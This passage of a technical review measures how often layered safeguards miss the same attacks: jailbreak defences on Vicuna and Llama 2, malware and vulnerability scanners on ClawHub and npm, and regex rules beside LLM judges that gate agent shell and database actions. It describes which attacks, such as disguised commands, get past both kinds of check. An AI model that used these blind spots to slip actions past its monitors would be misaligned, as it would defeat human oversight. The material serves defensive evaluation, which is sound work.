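The guard model missed only 3% of attacks, too few to say much about its correlations. The other six safeguards form 15 pairs, with phi coefficients from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, much less than the 0.094 spread among the three baseline figures. No pair's correlation could therefore be distinguished from that between two runs against the unprotected model.

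But most of these safeguards hardly worked. The attack succeeded 74% of the time against the bare model and 72% to 75% against five of the six safeguards. Comparing two safeguards that change almost nothing is close to comparing two runs against the bare model, so a phi near 0.620 is unsurprising. The result is good evidence that a high phi can arise without any shared weakness in the safeguards, but it is weak evidence about pairs that stop a substantial share of attacks.

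Difficulty explained most of the correlation among the 15 pairs. The average phi fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, after controlling for how often each behaviour's attacks succeeded against the bare model. The random-intercept model predicted a phi of 0.487 from difficulty alone, or 83% of the observed figure. In that model, the standard deviation of difficulty was 2.73 on the log-odds scale. A safeguard that misses half the attacks on an average behaviour would therefore miss 94% on a behaviour one standard deviation harder to protect and 6% on one that much easier.

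The size of the difficulty effect changed with the target and with the attack. The table includes a second search method that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried on Vicuna:

| Target and search method | Attack success with no safeguard | Average baseline phi (range) | Largest excess over baseline | Association removed by holding difficulty constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, first method | 74% | 0.620 (0.564–0.658) | 0.026 | 71% |
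| Vicuna, second method | 22% | 0.296 (0.178–0.402) | 0.030 | 48% |
| Llama 2, first method | 15% | 0.304 (0.171–0.504) | 0.211 | 34% |

The baseline for Llama 2 varies too much between runs to be useful. It averaged 0.504 over the first two runs and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded that.

In an earlier version of the study, which pairs of safeguards appeared to share particular weaknesses depended on the grading and the thresholds. That version grouped behaviours by how many other safeguards had failed on them, which left about 15 behaviours in each group. After correction for multiple tests, only the two probes had a significant association, with a common odds ratio of 159. Regrading the responses reduced that ratio to 11.8 and made two other pairs significant. Changing the safeguards' thresholds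 left a different pair as the only significant one. A flaw in the random seeds also meant that two safeguards that neither blocked nor changed anything would replay the same search, so their results could differ only through noise in the grading.

### Why the remainder is not proof of a shared mechanism

Correlation that remains after adjusting for difficulty can safely be called a shared weakness only if the difficulty score captures all of the difficulty and nothing else. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each behaviour's difficulty from only a few runs, and an imprecise measure leaves some of the effect of difficulty in the remaining correlation. Their safeguards also shared a grader and a benchmark, either of which could make results agree.

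Jo and colleagues prove that for any correlation between checks, some model of attack difficulty can explain it away, which makes hard cases even harder to separate from shared weaknesses. For example, an analyst could sort attacks into four groups by the verdicts of two checks: both miss, only the first misses, only the second misses, and both catch. Within each group, each check always misses or always catches, so no correlation is left. Calling these groups "levels of difficulty" would account for all the correlation without showing why the checks miss the same attacks. More realistic models have a similar but weaker effect. When Jo and colleagues added dimensions to theirs, the remaining correlations between LLMs shrank towards zero. They advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds what difficulty should be allowed to explain, and to report results under several reasonable models.

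Whether a failure is a hard case or a shared weakness also depends on which checks are available. The package "indexed-btree" is a hard case for every check that reads only a package's contents, because it downloaded its later stages. If a defender could run the package in a sandbox, the same failure would be a weakness shared by those checks, which a different check might fix.

Yang tested whether judges share a weakness in spotting disguised commands, which appeared in 65 of the 560 harmful actions. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised one than an undisguised one. But each pair of judges shared at most three misses on disguised actions, so the test could rule out only a strong effect. The judges might also share some other weakness.

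Correlated errors sometimes have possible explanations beyond hard cases and shared weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLMs and another kind of judge. Its possible explanations include overly literal reading, shared training priors, reluctance to give top scores and disagreement among the human raters. Disagreement among raters is a problem with the reference labels, so a better judge or an easier item would not fix it. The paper concludes of these explanations that "our data cannot tell them apart".

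### Experiments that could identify a shared weakness

Testing whether something causes correlated errors requires changing it while keeping the attacks the same. Hossain and colleagues did this for GRPO, a form of preference training that was one suspected cause. They compared three small models, each with two prompts, before and after the training, on the same 1,178 pairs of responses. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so the training did not produce the much higher correlations seen among leading commercial models. However, lightly adjusting small models may not reproduce the effects of a company's training on a large one.

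Alotaibi and Ahmed suspected that their safeguards failed together because all seven protected the same model. They suggest changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed. If the shared model is responsible for the remaining correlation, deeper safety training should reduce it. Their two targets, Llama 2 and Vicuna, allow only a rough test, because the models differ in more than safety training, the attack succeeded far less often on Llama 2, and the probes had to be retrained for it. The average phi among the 15 pairs was 0.285 on Llama 2 and 0.585 on Vicuna, but the baseline without safeguards was also lower on Llama 2 by about as much. With difficulty held constant, the correlation was 0.187 on Llama 2 and 0.171 on Vicuna, so there is no sign of the predicted drop.

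A signature scanner and an LLM judge might miss the same attacks because both rely on the same public record of known malware. To test this, an evaluator could build two versions of the judge, one given examples from that record and one given equally useful examples from elsewhere, and run both versions and the scanner on the same attacks. The evaluator would need to compare the judge's total misses as well as the joint misses, because a judge that improved overall would share fewer misses with the scanner even if the record had nothing to do with it. In the worked example, removing the shared weakness cuts joint misses from 77 to 52 while the second check still misses 140 attacks. The same pattern here would suggest that the shared record causes some of the joint misses. Repeated runs of each version would show how much of the change could be noise.

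If the suspected cause is a feature of the attacks, the evaluator can change the attacks instead. Yang's disguised and undisguised commands were different actions, so they may have differed in other ways too. Testing two versions of each action, identical except for the disguise, would avoid that problem.

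## Software scanning with antivirus engines, static analysers and LLMs

Long before LLMs could read code, researchers were measuring how much malware combinations of antivirus engines caught. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) used VirusTotal to run 1,599 samples of self-propagating malware through the signature engines of 32 antivirus products. Honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, had collected the samples over 178 days. Using more than one engine brought significant gains, according to the summary by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) in *Diversity for Security*. Every sample was malware, so the study could not measure how many false alarms extra engines would add. The same group remarked in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that security guidance often prescribes diverse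 defences, but that evidence of their effectiveness is rare.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the *collective detection power* of a set of tools as the share of attacks that at least one of them detects. The joint miss rate is the share that they all miss. In several experiments the survey cites, combinations of anti-malware programs missed some infections.

A third or fourth check may also add much less than the second did. *Beyond the Hype* (2020) tested four malware detectors: two that ran on the protected computer, one using signatures and the other machine learning, and two that watched the network. Their detection rates were only 33% to 55%. Pairing the signature tool with any of the others caught far more malware, but using all four caught only slightly more than a pair. If the tools' misses had been independent, a third tool would have caught at least 33% of what the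 first two missed. The small gain suggests that much of the remaining malware was hard for all four to detect.

### Antivirus engines that copy one another

VirusTotal's list of engines is less diverse than it looks. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) counts 76 engines from 72 vendors, because four vendors supply two each. Copying between vendors is probably a larger problem, and *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews the evidence for it. Mohaisen and Alrawi noticed that many engines' detections followed those of a leading product, and suspected that vendors were copying or sharing information. Another team scanned 14,000 malware samples every day for over a year and found five groups of engines that tended to change their verdicts at similar times. Some engines actively changed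 their verdicts to match those of other vendors.

When one engine copies another's detections, its own miss rate falls but their combined miss rate stays the same. If engines A and B each independently miss 20% of malware, 4% gets past both. If B then adopts every detection that A makes, B's miss rate falls from 20% to that same 4%. The pair still misses 4%, so A no longer adds anything to B. Multiplying the miss rates, now 20% and 4%, would predict a combined miss rate of 0.8%, a fifth of the true figure.

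Copying also takes time, so an evaluation that scans old samples credits the copier with detections it would not have made on the day the malware appeared, when a registry has to decide whether to publish a package.

### Shared flags on ClawHub

ClawHub treats VirusTotal's engines as one scanner and runs static analysis and the partly LLM-based SkillSpector alongside it. Koc and colleagues compared the three on 67,453 skills from a 31 May 2026 snapshot. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, static analysis 4,434 and SkillSpector 32,856. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that the pairs agree only slightly more than chance would predict.

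The 10.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as static analysis. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the two would have shared only 13.5% of their combined flags. The published counts give these figures for each pair:

| Pair | Flagged by both | Expected by chance | Share of combined flags | Highest possible share |
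|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 6.5% | 84.9% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 10.4% | 13.5% |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. Cohen's kappa for the two is only 0.082, but it could not have exceeded 0.14 because SkillSpector flagged far more skills. The two therefore agree a good deal about which skills look risky, but SkillSpector also flags nearly 30,000 that static analysis does not.

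Many of those other flags are warnings about access rather than findings of malice. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files using an existing login. ClawHub's final verdict was "clean", and Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the score describes the access that a user would be granting. If ClawHub blocked every skill that SkillSpector flags, it would block 33% of the skills it now judges clean.

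### Skills labelled malicious

The final verdicts allow a count of misses, though a flawed one. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150, static analysis 26 and SkillSpector 14. Adding the scanners one at a time shows how little the second and third contributed:

| Scanners in the stack | Malicious skills that none of them flagged |
|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 56 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 52 |
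| All three | 50 |

If the three scanners had missed independently, about 46 malicious skills would have got past all of them. The actual number, 50, is close to that, but independence helps little when the second and third scanners miss 87% and 93% of the malicious skills.

Koc and colleagues attribute SkillSpector's low count to its focus on excessive permissions and poor disclosure, whereas most of the evidence of malware was in bundled code. That is plausible, but some of the misses may simply reflect missing results. SkillSpector had no completed result for 1,247 skills, and the analysis counts those as not flagged. If many of the malicious skills were among them, SkillSpector missed fewer than it appears to have.

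The suspicious skills, which the registry classifies as needing review, are a larger sample of 25,504. SkillSpector missed 6,295 of them. VirusTotal and static analysis together caught 15% of those misses, compared with 23% of all suspicious skills. They were therefore less useful on the skills that SkillSpector missed than their overall detection rate suggests, even though the scanners' flags rarely overlapped.

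All of these counts depend on the verdicts of ClawHub's LLM reviewer, which reads the three scanners' results. A VirusTotal detection was part of the evidence for a malicious verdict, so VirusTotal's 73% detection rate is probably too high. A harmful skill that no scanner flagged was presumably more likely to receive a clean verdict, which would hide joint misses. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but say it does not inflate disagreement between the scanners. They are right about the overlap of flags, but that doesn't make the counts of misses more reliable. People have independently confirmed that some ClawHub skills are malicious, but the released dataset does not include those human labels.

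Four of the paper's six authors work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and the other two work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub's scanning with NVIDIA. The figures are not favourable to SkillSpector, so these interests matter more for the paper's interpretation that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners.

### Joint misses against human labels

Xiong and Zhang found a similar pattern of flags in a snapshot taken three weeks later. Of 61,990 skills with a verdict from all three of ClawHub's scanners, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 and all three flagged 446. An LLM scanner was the only one to flag 15,874. It flagged far fewer skills overall than SkillSpector did in the other study, so it may be a different scanner or version.

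Xiong and Zhang warn that so little overlap does not show that the scanners complement one another, because this requires knowing what each catches among the others' misses. Their human labels make that calculation possible. The 180 labelled skills came from ten groups, seven defined by which scanners had flagged a skill and three by how much access an unflagged skill seemed to need. Weighted to represent the full pool of 276, the labels gave these estimates:

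| Scanner | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Flags that were correct | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61.1% (52.9–70.2%) | 67.4% | 18.7% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% (19.4–31.1%) | 50.7% | 15.5% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% (16.5–27.3%) | 74.8% | 4.6% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of skills deserving a flag that a scanner flagged, so its miss rate is 100% minus its sensitivity. Together, the rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. The LLM scanner missed about 42 of them. VirusTotal and static analysis both missed about 37 of those 42, so together they caught only four or five.

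If the three scanners had missed independently, only about 24 skills would have got past them all. The true number of joint misses is roughly between 30 and 45, accounting only for sampling error. Of the skills the LLM scanner missed, 89% also got past both VirusTotal and static analysis, compared with the 59% expected if misses were independent. The LLM scanner alone flagged 61% of the skills that deserved flagging, and adding the other two raised this only to 65%.

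VirusTotal or static analysis flagged about 25 skills in the pool that the LLM scanner had cleared, but only four or five of those deserved a flag. That rate, about 18%, is no higher than the 24% among skills that no scanner flagged. These 25 flags would count as disagreement in a comparison of flags and make the scanners look complementary, but about 20 were false alarms.

This is strong evidence against inferring from low overlap that scanners complement each other, but weaker evidence about the scanners themselves. The estimate for those 25 skills rests on few labelled cases. The labels also cover problems such as privacy risks, which an antivirus engine is not designed to find, so VirusTotal might add much more on malware alone. The LLM scanner may also have caught nearly everything the other scanners caught because it had access to their results, as ClawHub's LLM reviewer does.

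### Malicious npm packages

The npm comparison by Guo and colleagues has a narrower definition of harm and a much larger sample. The LLM-based IntelGuard missed 6.2% of all malicious packages, but about 26% of those that the conventional scanner GuardDog missed.

Phi for GuardDog and IntelGuard is about 0.27, and the odds ratio is about 8. The true overlap could be higher, because GuardDog's findings influenced the reference labels. IntelGuard was still well worth adding, since it caught roughly 480 of GuardDog's 650 or so misses and added about 70 false alarms among 7,288 harmless packages.

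About 0.4% of the harmless packages also triggered false alarms from both tools, roughly ten times the share expected if their errors were independent. Presumably some harmless packages look like malware to any scanner, and vice versa.

### Known vulnerabilities in source code

Vulnerability scanners have a different task from malware scanners, because the developer made a mistake and is not trying to hide anything. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. Four were conventional static analysers and five were specialised LLM-based detectors. The other two, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, were general coding agents, which search and read a project much as a programmer would.

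The agents found far more vulnerabilities than the conventional analysers. Of the Java vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 127 and Codex 99, while SpotBugs found 23 and CodeQL 22. Semgrep found 7 of the 105 it could check for. The LLM-based tools also accounted for most of the vulnerabilities that only one tool found. At most three were unique to CodeQL, all of them path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The two agents found many of the same vulnerabilities.

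The totals for each type of vulnerability limit how many Claude Code and CodeQL can both have missed:

| Java vulnerability | Known cases | Claude Code missed | CodeQL found | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 49 | 5 | 16 | 0 to 5 |
| Command injection | 11 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 28 | 10 | 1 | 9 or 10 |
| Code injection | 17 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Resource leak | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
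| **All** | **155** | **28** | **22** | **17 to 28** |

CodeQL caught at most 11 of the 28 vulnerabilities that Claude Code missed. If the two tools' misses were independent, both would have missed about 24. That is within the range the totals allow, so the totals cannot show whether the tools tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. For three of the five vulnerability types, CodeQL added almost nothing as a second check. Even with SpotBugs and Semgrep added, at least 12 of the 28 would have been missed.

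These results may favour the LLMs because the vulnerabilities were already public and the models could have learned about them in training. However, Li and colleagues inspected the agents' sessions and found no explicit reliance on that knowledge. They ran each LLM configuration only once.

### A shared cause of misses

Li and colleagues then tested one suspected cause of the misses. A tool that looks for memory leaks has to know which functions allocate memory and which release it. Large projects write their own functions for this, and a tool that doesn't recognise them will miss leaks that involve them. In one Linux kernel example, four of the methods missed a leak involving a project-specific allocation function. The two agents searched the source file, which has more than 17,000 lines, but did not identify the function.

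The researchers gave four tools a list of each project's allocation and release functions and tested them again on the same 50 memory leaks:

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit (specialised LLM tool, using GPT-5.4) | 0 | 24 |

Without the list, Claude Code missed 10 leaks and CodeQL found only 3, so at least 7 leaks must have escaped both tools. With the list, at most 2 can have escaped both. The same missing information had limited the LLM agent and the conventional analyser. Supplying it cut their shared misses by at least 5, whereas adding CodeQL to Claude Code without the list could have caught at most 3 more leaks. However, a defender won't usually have a perfect list.

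Most of CodeQL's remaining misses occurred because its built-in rules mainly follow memory that belongs to a single function and often lose track of memory stored in a larger data structure. RepoAudit uses the same model as Codex but found about half as many leaks, even with the list. This is because it asks the model to describe paths through the code in a fixed format, and these descriptions were often incomplete or unreadable to the next stage.

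### LLM tools that contain static analysis

Some tools described as LLM-based leave much of the detection to conventional program analysis. IRIS uses an LLM to find the functions in a project that handle untrusted data or perform sensitive operations, then uses CodeQL to trace data between them. In KNighter, an LLM writes rules for the Clang Static Analyzer. INFERROI uses an LLM to identify where code acquires and releases resources, then checks the possible paths through the code algorithmically.

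Scanning code with both IRIS and CodeQL therefore means running CodeQL twice, with different lists of functions. The LLM can correct an incomplete list, but IRIS will still miss a flow that CodeQL cannot trace, whichever model it uses. IRIS found 43 of 105 Java vulnerabilities with GPT-4 and only 33 with the newer GPT-5.4, although the share of its warnings that matched known vulnerabilities rose from 5% to 7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fixed workflow limits these tools more than the model does.

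Program analysis can also give an LLM tool different weaknesses from an agent's. The agents missed more vulnerabilities in large files, which they have to search and read. File size made little difference to IRIS and INFERROI, which analyse a compact representation of the code. Pairing an agent with such a tool might therefore be more useful than pairing two agents, though testing that would require counting the vulnerabilities in large files that both members of a pair miss.

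The number of extra warnings alone could decide whether a developer uses both tools. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects. On the nine in C or C++, Codex gave 22 warnings in total, of which 2 were false. CodeQL averaged 753 warnings per project, and 86% of those sampled were false. One multimedia project accounted for 6,345 of CodeQL's warnings, mostly because its programmers left out checks that the project's own conventions made unnecessary. A developer who added CodeQL to Codex would have to read all of CodeQL's warnings to find anything Codex had missed.

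Codex labelled the sampled warnings as true or false, so it could have favoured its own. The researchers manually checked up to five true and five false warnings per tool on each project and agreed with 94% of Codex's labels. Codex raised so few warnings that the manual checks should have covered all of them, so self-grading is unlikely to explain its low false-alarm rate.

### Joint misses on SQL injection tests

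*Friends or Foes?*, by Ramires, Bashir and colleagues, reports results for every combination of two static analysers and two LLMs. All four looked for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands through a web application's input. The static analysers were KAVe, a research tool, and SonarQube, a commercial one. One LLM, GPT-4o, received a short prompt asking whether the code was safe. The other, a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had been trained for the task on similar test cases.

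Their balanced test set has 709 vulnerable cases and 709 harmless ones:

| Tool | Vulnerable cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 544 |
| Qwen | 72 | 54 |
| KAVe | 525 | 89 |
| SonarQube | 558 | 54 |

GPT-4o missed few vulnerabilities mainly because it flagged nearly everything. The next table gives the joint misses of each pair and the false alarms that would follow from flagging a case whenever either tool does. (The paper's own tables differ by one or two cases on some of the joint misses.)

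| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses | Harmless cases flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Qwen | 3 | 15 | 571 |
| KAVe and SonarQube | 413 | 464 | 116 |
| GPT-4o and KAVe | 21 | 17 | 565 |
| GPT-4o and SonarQube | 23 | 28 | 545 |
| Qwen and KAVe | 53 | 20 | 117 |
| Qwen and SonarQube | 57 | 57 | 97 |

The two LLMs shared five times as many misses as expected if their misses were independent, and the two static analysers also shared more than expected. Results varied for pairs of one LLM and one static analyser. SonarQube missed 28 of the 29 cases that GPT-4o missed, so it added almost nothing as a second check. SonarQube's misses were unrelated to Qwen's. KAVe missed only 28% of the cases that Qwen missed, compared with 74% of all cases.

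The separate miss rates of KAVe (74%) and SonarQube (79%) are too similar to help much in choosing which static analyser to add to Qwen. Adding KAVe would find 52 more vulnerabilities and raise 63 more false alarms, while adding SonarQube would find only 15 more vulnerabilities and raise 43 more false alarms.

The negative association between Qwen and KAVe may not carry over to other code. About 80% of the vulnerable cases came from a test suite published in 2018. In separate tests on that full suite, KAVe missed 77% of the vulnerabilities, largely because it didn't recognise unusual sources of input. Qwen, which was trained on other cases from the same suite, missed 3%. KAVe did better on newer cases, missing 56% of those from a 2022 suite. So some of the apparent complementarity probably comes from mixing test suites that are hard for different tools. The cases are also short programs written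 for testing, not code from real applications.

Ramires and colleagues report combined scores that are much better than any real stack could achieve, because a vulnerable case counts as correct if any tool flags it and a harmless case counts as correct if any tool clears it. No fixed rule could match this, since that would require already having the right answer whenever the tools disagree. For GPT-4o and Qwen, this scoring gives 27 false alarms, but a stack that flags a case if either model does would raise 571.

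One of their smaller test sets shows how two tools can miss all the same vulnerabilities for unrelated reasons. Its 30 vulnerable and 1,200 harmless cases all read input through two rarely used PHP functions. KAVe missed all 30 vulnerable cases because its list of input sources did not include those functions. Qwen also missed all 30, because nearly all its training examples in that set were harmless and it had learned to label every case safe. SonarQube caught all 30 and raised 30 false alarms.

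## Fixed rules beside LLM judges on agent actions

ClawHub's scanners can miss different attacks because they read different parts of a package. A gate on an AI agent's actions usually reads only the text of one proposed action, such as a shell command or a database query, before the agent carries it out. If a rule set and an LLM read the same text but miss different actions, the likely reason is that they judge it differently. Yang's study of rules and LLM judges measures that difference most directly.

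### The actions, the rules and the judges

Yang's 1,119 actions come from three collections, which the rules' developers knew to different degrees:

| Collection | To block | To allow | To warn about | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 129 | 133 | 38 | Developers tuned the rules on it |
| Patched | 344 | 188 | 98 | Developers wrote it after freezing a version of the rules, then added rules for cases that version missed |
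| Outside | 87 | 58 | 44 | Covers cloud accounts, databases, build systems and other areas that the rules did not target |
| **All** | **560** | **379** | **180** | |

The 560 actions to block measure misses, and the 379 to allow measure false alarms. The other 180 count towards neither.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) introduced a gate whose rules are 174 regular expressions, patterns that match particular strings of text. The gate rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form before matching. Without that step, the miss rate on the patched collection rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

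Four LLMs judged the same actions: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus, with the Opus judgments split between two versions. Each judge rated five kinds of risk and then chose to allow the action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. Yang's strict definition counts every decision except a block as a miss, including a referral.

### How often each pair missed the same actions

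The table gives the strict results for all ten pairs. The last column gives Yang's number of equivalent layers, which is 2 when the two checks are independent.

| Pair | Both missed | Expected if independent | Equivalent layers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 1.88 (1.60–2.22) |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 10.6 | 1.86 (1.60–2.16) |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8.5 | 2.09 (1.75–2.53) |
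| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 14.9 | 2.03 (1.75–2.36) |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7.5 | 1.34 (1.18–1.52) |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6.0 | 1.34 (1.18–1.52) |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 10.5 | 1.44 (1.27–1.63) |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8.3 | 1.32 (1.17–1.48) |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 14.5 | 1.30 (1.16–1.46) |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 11.7 | 1.22 (1.09–1.36) |

The four rule–judge pairs had 45 shared misses in total, close to the 42 expected if the misses were independent. Pairs of judges shared three to four and a half times as many misses as expected. The median phi was +0.014 for the rule–judge pairs (range −0.025 to +0.051) and +0.430 for the judge–judge pairs (range +0.328 to +0.603). All six judge–judge associations were significant, but none of the four rule–judge associations was.

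Comparing each rule–judge pair with each judge–judge pair gives 24 comparisons. The intervals in the table overlap in only two, both involving GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, and Yang's narrower intervals, obtained by resampling the actions, never overlap. If referrals count as catches, the exact intervals overlap in 10 of the 24 comparisons, all involving GPT-5.5, which then has only eight misses to compare.

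The same order appears in each collection, though less clearly:

| Collection | Rules and a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | No joint misses, so at least 1.39 to 1.56 | 1.17 to 1.31 |
| Patched | 1.66 to 1.82 | 1.24 to 1.46 |
| Outside | 1.75 to 2.05 | 1.26 to 1.62 |

Nearly all the intervals overlap within any one collection, so the separation is clear only when the collections are pooled. The outside scores for the rules also make them look better than they are, because the rules missed so much there that even complete overlap with a judge would have scored only 1.54 to 1.73.

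Pooling the collections also hides some association between the rules and the judges. With referrals counted as catches, the median phi between them was −0.08 in the tuning collection, +0.09 in the patched one and +0.10 in the outside one, but almost exactly zero overall. The data therefore give weaker support for multiplying the miss rates, which assumes the checks miss independently, than for the finding that a judge overlaps much less with the rules than with another judge.

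### Other judges and repeat runs

Choosing a second judge from another company made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on the patched and outside collections. DeepSeek and any one of the other judges were together worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while DeepSeek and the rules were worth 1.83 (1.54–2.18). The pair of DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 was worth 1.26 (1.09–1.45), no better than two Claude models.

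Yang also reran the three Claude judges with fixed model versions. Sonnet's misses fell from 107 to 31, mostly because the older Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 5. Its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of the 379 harmless actions. The rule–judge pairs were still worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers and the judge–judge pairs 1.20 to 1.37, and the two groups' intervals did not overlap.

Yang's May report describes an earlier test that paired a previous version of the rules with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge on the tuning and patched collections. Its published rates imply that the rules missed 29 of 473 attacks and the judge missed 9, with 2 missed by both. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.5. Two shared misses are too few to establish an association, but they also don't support multiplying the two miss rates to estimate how often both checks fail.

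In the same test, adding the judge increased coverage but also raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0% in the tuning collection and from 2.1% to 4.8% in the patched one. The judge often flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it lacked information about what the organisation allowed.

### What each check added to three judges

The three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 attacks, or 26 if referrals count as catches. Yang measured how many of those each further check would stop:

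| Check added | Its own misses | Catches among the 32 | Catches among the 26, if referrals count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 13 | 21 |
| Rules | 78 | 28 | 22 |
| Rules with an extra cloud pack | 62 | 28 | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 480 | 2 | 2 |

On its own, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the rules, but under the strict definition the rules stopped more than twice as many of the attacks that the other judges had missed. All four judges together let through 19 attacks, and adding the rules reduced that to 2. The rules paired with any single judge let through 7 to 14.

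Much of this advantage depends on what happens to referrals. If a human reviews them and stops the attacks, GPT-5.5 adds 21 catches and the rules add 22. All four judges together then miss 5 attacks, fewer than the rules miss when paired with Haiku, Opus or Sonnet. An organisation with reliable reviewers therefore has much less reason to prefer the rules to a fourth judge.

The cloud pack, a set of extra rules for cloud systems, cut the rules' misses from 78 to 62 but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. It blocked 15 additional attacks in the outside collection, but all four judges had already blocked each of them.

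Yang's second *AgentTrust* report (June 2026) suggests why. It divides threats into those with telltale text, such as a command that makes private storage public, and those whose danger depends on purpose or destination. In the outside collection, the pack's new patterns helped with actions that an LLM also recognises easily, raising the share of correct verdicts on cloud accounts and secrets from 40% to 70%. Scores for databases, monitoring and software packages stayed at 29%, 59% and 50%, while a strong LLM judge scored 86%, 78% and 80%.

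The June report goes further and argues that no rule could separate such threats from legitimate actions, because an engineer and a thief may read a stored password with the same command. But when the text is identical, an LLM given only that text can't separate them either. Both checks would need information about who requested the action and why.

The pack also made the rules look less independent of the judges. In the outside collection, it removed misses that the rules did not share with the judges but left the shared ones in place, so phi between the rules and Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27 (with referrals counted as catches). This increase came from the rules improving on easy cases and did not make the stack worse.

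### Why independence was not enough

The rules missed 52.9% of the attacks in the outside collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other collections. Even if two checks fail independently, one that misses half of all attacks will also miss about half of the attacks the other misses.

Suppose one LLM judge misses 10% of attacks. Adding independent rules that miss 6% would cut the joint miss rate to 0.6%, but rules that miss 53% would cut it only to 5.3%. Adding a second judge that also misses 10%, and whose misses correlate with the first judge's (phi = 0.43), would cut it to 4.9%. So in unfamiliar settings, adding a second judge is slightly better than adding rules.

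Yang's data show this reversal. In the patched collection, under the strict definition, stacks combining the rules with a judge let through significantly fewer attacks than stacks of two judges in all 12 comparisons. In the outside collection, only one of the 12 comparisons favoured the rules, and nine changed direction. Yang had planned to present the rules' superiority as a main finding but withdrew that claim.

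### Code snippets from another team

All three collections came from the project that built the rules, so Yang also used RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark of risky code. After exclusions, 558 Bash snippets remained. The rules missed 431 of them, and the three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407.

On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule–judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 and the judge–judge pairs 0.11 to 0.19. In the main test, the rule–judge pairs scored 0.86 to 1.10 and the judge–judge pairs 0.08 to 0.33. The rule–judge pairs still overlapped less than the judge–judge pairs, but the rules had lost about half of their apparent independence.

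The best judge missed 336 of the 558 snippets. If the rules' misses had been independent of the judge's, the rules would have caught about 76 of those. Judging from the reported scores, they caught only 35 to 40, so about 300 snippets got past both checks.

Some of this overlap reflects snippets that were hard for both the rules and the judges. When Yang compared snippets of similar difficulty, only one of the three rule–judge pairs still had a significant association, while the judges remained associated with each other. The scoring may also have contributed to the high miss rates, because Yang treated every snippet as something to block and counted a warning as a miss. The benchmark has no harmless snippets, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

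### How far the result extends

The repeat runs are reassuring about the judges but do little to test the rules. One author ran them all, with one main rule set and mostly the same actions. The 50-pattern blocklist's miss rate is too high for its scores to be informative, so it can't serve as a second example. The study therefore compares one set of regular expressions with several chat models, so it can't show that conventional and model-based checks generally miss different attacks.

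The developers' patches made little difference to the result. Yang also tested the rules as they stood before the patches, and in the patched collection they were worth 1.67 to 1.74 layers with a judge, compared with 1.66 to 1.82 afterwards. One attack accounted for the difference. The same project wrote both the rules and the actions, and people may tend to write test attacks of the kinds they already have rules for, which is a harder bias to remove. The weaker RedCode result is consistent with such a bias, although the snippets differ in other ways too.

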